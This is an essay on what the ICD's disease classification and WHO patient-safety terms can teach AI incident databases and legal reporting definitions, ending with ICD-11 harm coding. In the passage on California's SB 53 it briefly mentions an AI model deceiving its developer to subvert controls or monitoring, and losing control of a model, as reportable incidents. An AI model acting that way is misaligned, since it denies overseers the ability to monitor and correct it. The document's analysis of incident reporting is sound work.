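# What Disease Classification Teaches About Classifying AI Incidents and Hazards

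## What disease classifications and AI incident databases record

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), first issued in 1900, is the standard set of categories countries use to count illnesses, injuries and causes of death. Public collections of harmful or worrying events involving artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer and have no comparable standard. The people who run them differ on what an AI incident is, how to sort incidents, and whether to include events that hurt nobody. Medicine has worked on similar problems for more than a century. How much of that experience applies to AI incidents depends on what each system is meant to record, and the systems differ in this more than their names suggest.

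### What a classification is for

The World Health Organization (WHO), which maintains the ICD, follows an international standard in defining a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories to aggregate data". This means that every case belongs to exactly one category, so a statistician can add up the categories to get the total number of cases without missing any or counting any twice. Two countries can compare their deaths from tuberculosis only if their coders assign the same kinds of death to the same category, which is why WHO treats the coding rules as part of the classification.

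No list of diseases will ever be complete, so the ICD uses residual categories to give every case a place. "Other specified" covers conditions that have no category of their own, and "unspecified" covers records too vague to assign to a specific category.

A disease classification contains no individual cases. Those are recorded in a register, such as a national file of death certificates or a cancer registry, where each entry represents a particular person at a particular time. A register can exist without a classification, as a series of individual descriptions, but nobody can tabulate its entries until someone decides which ones count as alike.

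A classification also differs from a vocabulary, which WHO calls a terminology. Doctors use a terminology to record whatever detail they want to keep, such as a body part, a finding, or a suspected cause. It gives no detail priority over another, and it has no residual categories, so a doctor cannot use it to report something that nobody has yet defined. ICD-11, the current revision, combines the two. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026), it has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories and a search tool that covers over 1.6 million terms in several languages, so coders can reach the same category from many different wordings.

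Categories that suit one purpose may suit another badly. Governments and hospitals use the ICD for mortality statistics, billing, allocating money and studying patient safety. WHO meets some of these different needs by deriving special versions, for dermatology, primary care and mental health among others, from one common store of concepts, which gives specialists more suitable categories while national statisticians keep a common classification.

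### From a list of deaths to ICD-11

The ICD originally listed only causes of death. The French physician Jacques Bertillon published his Classification of Causes of Death in 1893. The first revision, in 1900, kept much the same structure, according to *International classification of diseases*, an entry in the online medical reference Radiopaedia. The next four revisions, in use between 1909 and 1948, made only small changes.

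In 1948, WHO took charge of the sixth revision and extended it from deaths to illness. A person dies once but may fall ill many times and have several conditions at once, so a classification of illness has to handle cases that overlap in one patient. The seventh, eighth and ninth revisions followed at intervals of about ten years. ICD-10 took effect in 1993, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organization, and ICD-11 followed 29 years later, in 2022.

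The ICD has a treaty organization behind it and more than a century of practice, but moving from one version to the next still takes years. WHO's member states approved ICD-11 in May 2019, and adoption is still slow. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but countries may keep using it for as long as they need to, with no penalty for switching late. In May 2026 WHO counted 132 countries at some stage of implementation. Dublin Core gives the same total for May 2024, when only 14 countries had begun to collect or report data in ICD-11 and most of the rest were translating it or running pilots. Countries may have advanced from one stage to the next since then without changing the total. The Pan American Health Organization, or PAHO (2026), ran a course in coding deaths under ICD-11 for professionals from 18 countries between April and July 2026.

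*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) goes beyond borrowing medicine's way of counting and proposes treating faults in AI systems as diseases, with diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. It presents a prototype manual of 45 disorders in nine chapters, drafted with the help of language models and without expert consensus. This manual classifies the conditions of machines, whereas the ICD's methods for deaths and injuries apply to events that harm people. Those methods are useful for such events whether or not a machine can be ill.

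### Four collections of AI harms and risks

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organization, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID) so that developers and the public can learn from past failures, as similar databases allow in aviation and computer security. Contributors submit reports, which are mostly news articles but include some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The typical contributor reads about an incident and submits the article, though a few run keyword alerts or search the press in other languages. Human editors then decide what becomes an incident and group reports of the same event under one number.

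The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By mid-November the newest entry on its front page was Incident 1828. This is a serial number, not a total, but the numbering shows how fast the collection grows. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 108 new incident numbers for the three months to the end of January. Atherton reported 148 for May through July, and about 210 more followed in the next three and a half months. Daniel Atherton, who writes these roundups for the database, warns against using such batches to measure how often harm occurs. One cluster in the May–July batch came from a deliberate search of past local reporting in Kosovo, which found cases that the international press had largely ignored.

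The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the groups that concern AI. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (roughly, something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated, and write the summary and most of the other fields. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports and says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

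This method produces far more entries. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), about ten times as many entries in all. On 12 November 2026, AIM showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards together. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on largely overlapping sources, and they found more duplicates in AIM and more articles about general trends rather than single events, so the OECD has not necessarily found ten times as much harm.

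AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that likewise accepts submissions from the public. Its scope is wide. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition under which an incident has to become public but need only "potentially" cause harm. The name also covers controversies, as well as automated systems that other collections might not regard as AI.

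Unlike all of these, the MIT AI Risk Repository contains no events. Peter Slattery, of the research group MIT FutureTech, and colleagues built it by combining many existing classifications of AI risks into broader frameworks. These sort risks by cause and by subject, with the subjects divided into seven domains and 24 subdomains. As *Medicine for artificial intelligence* notes, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks leave out how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. The number of risks listed therefore does not show how often AI harms people.

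AI incident databases also differ from medicine in how they get their cases. Mortality statistics come mainly from civil registration, through which a state tries to record every death, whereas the three event databases depend mostly on what journalists choose to cover. The European Union and California legally require some AI incidents to be reported, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these rules cover few events and do not require the authorities to publish the reports. The public record therefore leans towards sudden, dramatic harms reported in English. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes in a country with little press interest may never enter it. Better categories would not fix this, because they only help sort cases that have been recorded.

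### Databases, incident taxonomies and risk taxonomies

AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are databases and correspond to medicine's registers. An entry normally records something that happened, or nearly happened, at a particular time and place. An incident taxonomy corresponds to the ICD because it supplies categories for recorded events but contains no events itself. Writers on AI harms often speak of these databases and taxonomies as if they were all rival lists of the same thing.

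AIID shows the separation most clearly, because its editors let researchers attach several taxonomies to the same incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by the harm they did. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by the system's purpose, the technique it used and the technical fault behind the event. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 214 incidents had CSET classifications and 188 had Goals, Methods, and Failures classifications, out of more than 750 in the database. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy yet covered the whole database. Totals drawn from these annotations therefore can't stand for the whole database, just as a health ministry that had coded fewer than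 a third of its country's deaths could not publish a national mortality table.

Atherton's roundup for May through July is closer in form to a statistical classification. It divides the 148 new incidents into ten groups, from scams (27) to economic and employment harms (5), and the group sizes add up to 148. Because each incident is counted only once, one that fits two groups is missing from one of them. Atherton put the suicide of a teenager in Laredo, Texas, to which an AI-generated video allegedly contributed, in the group for chatbots, self-harm and violence, so a reader counting deaths that involve synthetic video will not find it under synthetic media. Atherton describes the groups only as an editorial convenience. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly arranges AIM's reports under 14 themes to follow how press attention shifts.

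Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in having several incident taxonomies, since one may classify events by cause and another by the damage they did. They worry more about conflicting definitions of an incident, because a definition can determine what companies must report by law. Their view seems right for research, but comparing one year with the next requires at least one taxonomy that coders apply to every record. WHO's practice of deriving special versions from a common base suggests that a shared taxonomy can coexist with specialized ones.

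A risk taxonomy, such as the MIT repository's, lists harms that AI might cause, including some that no one has suffered. It is meant to help people think of dangers in advance, so its categories do not need past cases to justify them. The boundary between risk taxonomies and incident classifications blurs when someone uses risk categories to sort events. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project in which language models sort AIID's incidents under several taxonomies, including MIT's own risk taxonomies. The categories come from a survey of what people feared. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of realized harm as an open problem.

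### One list or two

Two entries that AIM dates to 10 November 2026 show the difficulty of recording actual and potential harms in the same way. In Kocaeli, Turkey, fraudsters hacked WhatsApp accounts and used AI to imitate the owners' writing style, and several of the owners' contacts sent the fraudsters money. In Bulgaria, the ombudsman objected to a proposed law under which an automated system would trigger reviews of medical disability decisions. Nobody had lost a payment under the law, because it was still only a proposal. The OECD monitor labels the Turkish fraud an incident and the Bulgarian warning a hazard, but it lists them together and uses one record format for both. Both records give "Economic/Property" as a type of harm, and the Bulgarian one names the general public as an affected party.

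AIID's definition of an incident covers near harm as well as harm, so both are numbered in the same series. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, struck a roadside stone wall on 9 November, the first day of a passenger trial, and no one was hurt. The editors have a separate class, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or come to light.

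Listing possible and realized harms together produces totals like AIM's 18,935, which don't show how many of the events did damage. A shared record format has more to recommend it, provided that each record also has a harm status field with the options "occurred", "did not occur" and "unknown". An investigator could then trace a warning about one kind of system to a later injury from the same kind. Complete separation would protect the counts but make that connection harder to find. WHO's ICD includes chapters on the external causes of injury and on factors that influence health in the same classification as diseases, so it is not a precedent for complete separation, and a table of deaths drawn from it still counts only people who have died.

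## Hazard, near miss, incident and harm

A harm status field depends on agreement about where possible harm ends and actual harm begins, but the organizations that define AI incidents draw that line in different places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Its own working definition covers both near misses and events that caused harm, while the OECD treats near misses as hazards. A narrowly avoided collision would therefore count as an incident under the paper's definition but not under the OECD's.

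### WHO's patient safety terms

Hospitals faced this problem earlier, because they wanted staff to report the mistakes they caught in time as well as those that injured someone. In 2009 WHO published terms for this purpose in its *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety*. The framework defines a hazard as a circumstance, agent or action with the potential to cause harm, and a patient safety incident as an event or circumstance that "could have resulted, or did result, in unnecessary harm to a patient".

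WHO recognizes four kinds of incident. A reportable circumstance is a situation with significant potential for harm, such as an intensive care unit that is grossly understaffed for a whole shift. WHO illustrates the other three with a unit of blood connected to the wrong patient's line. If someone notices before the infusion starts, the event is a near miss, because it did not reach the patient. If the patient receives the blood but it is compatible, the event is a no-harm incident. If the patient reacts to the blood and dies, the event is a harmful incident, also called an adverse event.

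These terms sort events by how far they got and not by how bad they might have been. "Incident" is the broad word, so a hospital's incident total reveals little about injuries until somebody splits it into the four kinds. The scheme has a flaw that returns in the AI definitions. WHO describes a reportable circumstance as a situation in which "no incident occurred", yet lists it among the kinds of incident. Even in medicine, a standing condition fits badly into a list of events. (ICD-11 has its own codes for events that caused no injury.)

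### The OECD, AIID and AIAAIC definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard lists the same harms but says the system "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so the two definitions differ only in whether the harm has happened.

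The OECD defined more serious forms of incident and hazard in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a paper by Karine Perset and Luis Aranda. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. They interpret harm broadly, placing psychological harm under health, disinformation under rights and an organization's lost reputation under property. An incident can happen before a system is released, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training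 a model on someone else's material.

AIID's definition is wider in one respect. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that editors record what their sources claim without ruling on it. In a near harm event, the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system prevented that harm. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard contained the event.

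Everything short of this goes into AIID's second class, the issue, which is an alleged harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". An undetected harm may already have injured someone, so a count of issues may include harms that have already occurred.

AIAAIC puts actual and potential harm in a single category. The definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers any public event that "causes or potentially causes harm".

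### What companies must report by law

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. In the wording quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), an incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with this text, and neither definition covers near misses. Any breach of a fundamental rights obligation meets the Act's definition, while the OECD requires a serious breach. The OECD also adds labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities.

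Article 73 of the Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. They have 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Separately, Article 55 has since August 2025 required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

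California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest models, measured by the computing power used to train them) to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is broadly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage;
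- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only type of incident on the list that counts without injury or damage. It must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. So the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody gets hurt, but a model deceiving its developer's engineers may be one. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

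New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no reporting duty yet.

| Term | What it covers | Does it require actual harm? |
|---|---|---|
| WHO hazard | A circumstance, agent or action with the potential to cause harm | No |
| WHO reportable circumstance | A situation with significant potential for harm | No |
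| WHO near miss | An incident that did not reach the patient | No |
| WHO no-harm incident | An event that reached the patient but caused no discernible harm | No |
| WHO harmful incident | An incident that harmed a patient | Yes |
| OECD incident | An event or circumstance in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes |
| OECD serious incident | The same, with death or another serious harm | Yes |
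| OECD hazard | An event or circumstance in which AI "could plausibly lead to" an incident | No |
| OECD serious hazard | The same, for a serious incident or disaster | No |
| AIID incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system | No, near harm is enough |
| AIID issue | An alleged harm or near harm "yet to occur or be detected" | No, though undetected harm may exist |
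| AIAAIC incident | A public event that "causes or potentially causes harm" | No |
| EU serious incident | An incident or malfunction that leads to a listed serious harm or a breach of rights obligations | Yes, or a breach |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | One of four listed events | Yes, except for deception of the developer |

### Three meanings of an OECD hazard

The OECD's hazard category combines three things that call for different treatment. The 2024 OECD paper expressly includes near misses, which are events. It also includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context, which are standing conditions. Finally, it includes "AI-related risks" that could lead to incidents, which can include forecasts such as the Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a proposed law.

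AIM's hazard total has no consistent unit because it combines near misses, standing conditions and forecasts. A near miss happens at a particular time and place, so a database can count it once. A standing condition, such as a faulty map used by self-driving cars, persists over time, and it is unclear whether to count it as one hazard, one for every car that uses the map, or one for every journey. A forecast is dated only by when somebody made it, and ten experts may give the same warning about a single danger.

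*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed reporting form, which has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field is severity, with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This single scale combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. If the options are read as a ranking, a bus that nearly hits a crowd counts as less severe than one that scrapes a parked car.

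An early CSET taxonomy did better by using a separate field to record whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. Of the 100 incidents counted on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, CSET's annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. But the taxonomy's severity scale still mixed harm with near misses. Its "severe" level includes events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a researcher who counts severe incidents without checking the near-miss field will overstate the damage.

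### Four test cases

The table below applies each set of definitions to four cases. It uses WHO's terms by analogy, with people exposed to the AI system in place of patients, and ignores when the laws took effect and who they apply to.

| Definitions | Uber's red lights | Vulnerability shown only in a laboratory | Expert's public warning | Intangible harm nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
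| WHO | Near miss | Hazard | No category for a warning | No-harm incident, wrongly |
| OECD | Serious hazard | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Incident |
| AIID | Incident | Issue | Issue or out of scope | Issue |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing until it becomes public |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Serious incident, if it breaches rights obligations |
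| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In December 2016, a San Francisco cab driver filmed what appeared to be a self-driving Uber going through a red light. Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light* describes a pedestrian stepping into the crosswalk as the car went through. Uber blamed human error and suspended the person monitoring the car. The *New York Times*, citing two anonymous employees and internal documents, reported that the cars' mapping programs were at fault and had missed at least six lights (relayed in Morris 2017, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*).

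Neither account mentions an injury. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard, and a serious one because a car can kill. Atherton and McGregor say unsafe manoeuvres by automated vehicles are ordinarily incidents, so the case belongs in AIID. But it does not fit their rule on near harm well, because nobody has identified an outside factor that prevented a collision, and at some of the other lights there may have been no one to hit.

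The AI Incident Database's *Incident 8* page is misleading. It states that Uber's system "harmed Pedestrians and Motorists", although its description mentions only cars running red lights. Atherton and McGregor's guide calls this field "harmed or nearly harmed parties", but the page shows only "harmed". The page also dates the event to August 2014, more than two years before the earliest press report attached to it. A researcher who relied on the page would count pedestrians as injured and record the injuries under the wrong year.

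**A vulnerability shown only in a laboratory.** When AIID introduced its "issue" category in 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of researchers who fooled machine learning systems by slightly altering street signs. They did not count this as an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. Under the OECD's wording, it is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, though how plausibly depends on whether any car on the road uses a system with the same weakness. It is unclear whether AIAAIC's definition covers the case, because there is potential for harm, but a published experiment hardly seems to be the kind of event the definition is meant for.

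McGregor and colleagues left out an article about the risks of deepfakes to online relationships because it lacked a specific example. Atherton and McGregor now exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios from incidents by default. The OECD's wording allows experts' public warnings to count as hazards, so AIM's hazard count can rise when experts give more warnings or journalists quote them more.

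A harm can be intangible and still be fully realized. If a hiring system marks down older applicants, for example, they suffer discrimination even though each of them sees only an ordinary rejection. Paeth and colleagues describe how CSET's later taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* gives each type its own levels of imminency and describes data on tangible harm as more consistent. People can easily forget that intangible harm may already have occurred when they use "potential" loosely for anything they cannot see.

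Under the OECD's definition, the rejected applicants have suffered a realized harm even if nobody has noticed it. The EU's definition also covers them if the employer's system breached their fundamental rights, although a provider can report only what it knows about. AIID would treat the case as an issue because the harm is "yet to be detected", even if a study found a statistical disparity without identifying particular decisions. WHO's terms handle the case worst because, with no discernible harm, it looks like a no-harm incident, and a lack of evidence is treated as a finding that nobody was harmed. A harm status of "unknown" avoids this mistake.

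CSET's instructions to annotators help to sort such cases. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators decide whether a specific harmed party is potentially identifiable, which can be true even if nobody has identified one yet. The rejected applicants qualify because the employer's files contain their names. A claim that AI has harmed "public trust" does not qualify, because there is no specific party an investigator could find.

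### Should an incident require actual harm?

A legal duty to report needs a precisely described event, and actual harm is only one way to provide it. One legal argument for reserving the word "incident" for actual harm is that a company with 15 days to report must know when that period begins. A death gives it a date, while something that "could plausibly lead to" a death does not. But harm is not always a clear trigger. A court may take years to establish that a hiring system breached anyone's rights, and "directly or indirectly" leaves open how remote a cause may be. Legislators can also describe an event that precedes harm closely enough to require reports of it, as SB 53 does for deception of the developer.

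European laws on critical infrastructure differ on whether an incident must cause harm. Fraunhofer, a German research organization, has collected definitions that include any event with the potential to disrupt a critical entity's operations, and others that require an "actual adverse effect" on the security of networks and information systems.

The case for comparable counts is stronger. A near miss enters the record only if someone notices and reports it, so a careful company may look more dangerous than a careless one. Counts of actual harm also depend on who is looking, as AIID's deliberate search of the Kosovo press showed. But they depend on it less, because a death or fraud usually leaves a record with a hospital, bank or court even if no journalist reports it.

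Combining harm and near misses under one name also misleads people who know the subject well. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes AIID as dedicated to tracking "realized harm", but its next sentence gives a total of more than 1,200 incidents, which includes near misses.

A harm status field would let a statistician exclude near misses if coders could fill it in, but CSET's 44 unclear cases out of 100 suggest that they often cannot. A harm-only definition has the same problem, because somebody would have to decide whether each of those 44 belonged in the database, and readers would never see the ones left out.

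The argument for counting near misses is that people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Aviation is the usual model. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the AI Incident Database attributes to decades of improvement in safety systems and training. Reports of close calls contributed to that improvement, but so did better aircraft and navigation, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reporting alone.

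The argument also assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes, which Uber's history only partly supports. In March 2018, 15 months after the San Francisco video, one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and that the human monitor had been looking at a phone. A corrected map would not have prevented her death. But in both events, Uber relied on human monitors to catch the software's mistakes. In 2016 Uber had blamed the monitor and, Morris notes, presented the red-light incident as a reason to build more self-driving cars. Independent investigators might have questioned the reliance on monitors. Much of a near miss's value therefore depends on whether someone with access to the system investigates it, rather than just entering it in a database.

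McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) argue in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that if regulators penalize companies for failing to disclose incidents, a second class that does not presume incident status lets a company disclose first and settle the classification later, perhaps in return for a waiver. This is a good reason to collect near misses, but also a reason not to call them incidents, since a company's lawyers are likely to resist the word. US aviation makes a similar distinction. Operators must always report accidents, but they can choose whether to report lesser incidents unless an authority demands it.

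The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns legal duties and statistics and the other concerns prevention. A harm status field can serve both. WHO uses "incident" for the whole group, while the OECD uses it only for the harmful part. The choice between these definitions matters much less than whether the published totals show how many events caused harm.

Standing conditions and forecasts fit the term less well, since they are not events, but a classification still needs a place for them. McGregor and colleagues describe at least nine reports of Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. None included a known misidentification, so AIID's editors had not admitted them as incidents. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a privacy violation, but then they would have had to ask whether human guards would have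 done the same harm without it. The new class, called "issues", let them keep the reports without answering that question.

### Making "plausibly" a usable test

The OECD sets no threshold for "plausibly". Its 2024 paper describes risk as a function of probability and severity, but the definition of a hazard gives no minimum for either. AIM leaves the judgement to language models, which label each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive. According to the OECD, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. An event could therefore be labelled a hazard even though one article reports an injury, if the other two are opinion columns about what might happen next.

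The US Department of Energy has a stricter wording for information security. Its *Incident* entry covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system. "Imminently" adds a time limit, which suits near misses but would exclude a defect that goes unnoticed for years.

AIID's rule on near harm also works well for events. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, an editor can identify both the sequence of events and the person who interrupted it. The exclusion of built-in safeguards is harder to reconcile with medical practice. WHO counts an error that did not reach the patient as a near miss, whoever or whatever caught it, and a hospital would want to know how often its last check had saved someone. Under WHO's approach, every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses could count as a near miss, which would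 produce far more cases than human editors could process. However, the companies that run the chatbots can count refusals automatically, and a sudden rise would be worth investigating.

Coders could apply the OECD's "plausibly" more consistently if each record had to state four facts: which AI system is in use, who or what is exposed to it, what further step would lead to harm, and what evidence shows that this step can happen. Uber's red-light violations would qualify, because a pedestrian was in the crosswalk and the missing step was a collision. The checkpoint cameras would also qualify, because people pass them every day and facial recognition has misidentified people elsewhere. The altered street signs would not qualify until someone showed that cars in use could be fooled in the same way. The deepfake warning and the Bulgarian bill would not qualify either, because neither concerns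 a particular system in use.

This test would exclude some real dangers, especially unprecedented ones. These dangers belong in a risk taxonomy, where nobody will mistake them for events.

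## How ICD-11 records events with and without harm

ICD-11 codes a mishap differently depending on whether it harms the patient. If a patient falls on a hospital ward and breaks a hip, the coder records the fracture, its cause and the fall. If the patient is unhurt, the coder uses a single code from another chapter. Statisticians can therefore count injuries and harmless falls separately.

### Harm, cause and mode

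WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* divides a case of harm from health care into the harm, its cause, and the mode, which is how the cause produced the harm. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* (Southern, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) points out that ICD-10 gave coders no way to link several diagnoses to the same adverse event. A record might list a bleed, a fall and two drugs, and a researcher would have to guess which of them belonged together.

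The harm can be almost any diagnosis in the ICD. The cause comes from one of four groups: drugs and other substances, procedures, devices, and other aspects of care. Each group has its own list of modes. For example, a drug can do harm through an overdose, an underdose or the wrong route into the body, and a device can do harm by breaking or coming loose.

Coders join the parts through postcoordination, which uses stem codes and extension codes. A stem code can stand alone, while an extension code only adds detail to a stem code, such as the name of a drug. A forward slash joins one stem code to another, and an ampersand attaches an extension code.

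Southern and colleagues give the example of a patient admitted to hospital to stabilize their diabetes. Someone mistakenly prescribed three times the usual dose of an antidiabetic drug, staff gave it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. The full code is 5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0.

| Code | Meaning | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5A21 | Hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) in the context of diabetes | Harm |
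| PL00 | Drug or other substance associated with harm in therapeutic use | Cause |
| XM8S35 | Antidiabetic | Detail about the cause |
| PL13.0 | Overdose | Mode |

In WHO's current guide, the first code appears as 5A21.Z, where Z means "unspecified". Because the parts stay separate, a researcher can search the same records for all overdoses, all harms from antidiabetic drugs or all cases of low blood sugar.

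Coders can use ICD-11's model even when no one made a mistake. One of WHO's examples is a patient who had hallucinations after taking the correct dose of mefloquine, a malaria drug. The mode is PL13.2, for harm from a drug despite correct dosage. AI databases need a similar option, because an AI system can injure someone while working as its developers intended. A coder required to name a malfunction in such a case would have to invent one.

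Coders also do not have to guess. In another of WHO's examples, a patient bleeds heavily the day after a hip operation and the record does not explain why, so the coder chooses "unspecified mode".

A case can also have several modes. *Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11* (Januel, Southern and Ghali, 2023) describes an infected catheter in an overworked unit where a nurse had failed to keep the equipment sterile. Its code for the case lists the failure of sterile precautions, the nurse's error and the excessive workload. ICD-11 has no specific code for workload, so the workload goes in a residual category. An AI incident often has a similar mixture of causes, such as a faulty output, a user who trusted it and an employer who left no time to check it.

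### Three questions before coding a harm

Eastwood, Khair and Southern (2022), in *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, set out a decision tree that their team developed while testing ICD-11 in Canada. WHO has since added it to the guide. The coder asks:

1. Did the patient experience an event or develop a condition in the context of health care?
2. Does the record document a causal link to a drug, device, procedure or other aspect of care?
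3. Did the patient suffer actual harm as a result?

The coder uses the three-part model only if all three answers are yes.

When a child swallows pills from his mother's bottle, this is not in the context of health care, so the coder uses the ordinary codes for accidental poisoning. WHO interprets that context broadly, though. It includes adults taking too much of their own prescribed medicine, whether because the doctor wrote the wrong dose or because they misunderstood the label. If they meant to harm themselves, the coder instead treats the case as a poisoning.

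In one of Eastwood and colleagues' examples, Mr Jones developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, three days after a knee replacement. His record shows that it began after the operation but not that the operation caused it, so the answer to the second question is no. The coder writes BC81.3&XT5R&XY69&XY7V, which means acute, postoperative atrial fibrillation that developed after admission. The code gives the timing but no cause or mode. A researcher can still compare thousands of such records to test whether knee operations cause heart problems, which a coder couldn't determine from Mr Jones's record alone.

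WHO lists words that help coders answer the second question. "Due to", "caused by" and "secondary to" indicate a causal link. "Possibly secondary to" requires judgement, but WHO notes that a clinician who writes it is still making a causal inference. If the record uses "associated with", the coder should ask the clinician or look for other evidence. "After", "following" and "during" indicate only timing. By this rule, a headline that someone died after talking to a chatbot reports only the order of events.

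The lists have exceptions where the context makes the cause obvious. A surgical wound cannot become infected without surgery, so the coder can assume the link. In other cases, the rule makes the data depend on how doctors write, because a cautious doctor may write "after" where a confident one would write "due to" about an identical patient.

Mrs Smith, another of Eastwood and colleagues' patients, became weak and fell after leaving the bathroom. Staff found her sitting up and alert, with no pain, bruises or cuts. The answer to the third question is no, so the coder uses only QA8E, the code for a fall in health care without injury or harm.

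Eastwood and colleagues tell coders to record harm if the patient needed an intervention or treatment, a changed course of treatment, a longer stay or a specialist's opinion. These are easy to find in a record, but they partly reflect how staff responded. A ward that calls a specialist after every fall would seem to have more harmful falls than one that waits to see whether the patient is in pain.

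### Matching codes for events without harm

QA8E is in Chapter 24, which covers factors that influence people's health or their contact with health services. A block of this chapter covers events in care that did no harm, and WHO divides it into the same four groups as the causes of harm. Many of the block's codes have a counterpart among the modes of harm in Chapter 23.

| Event | Code if it caused harm | Code if it did not |
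|---|---|---|
| Overdose | PL13.0 | QA70 |
| Wrong drug | PL13.3 | QA72 |
| Failure of sterile precautions | PL11.4 | QA52 |
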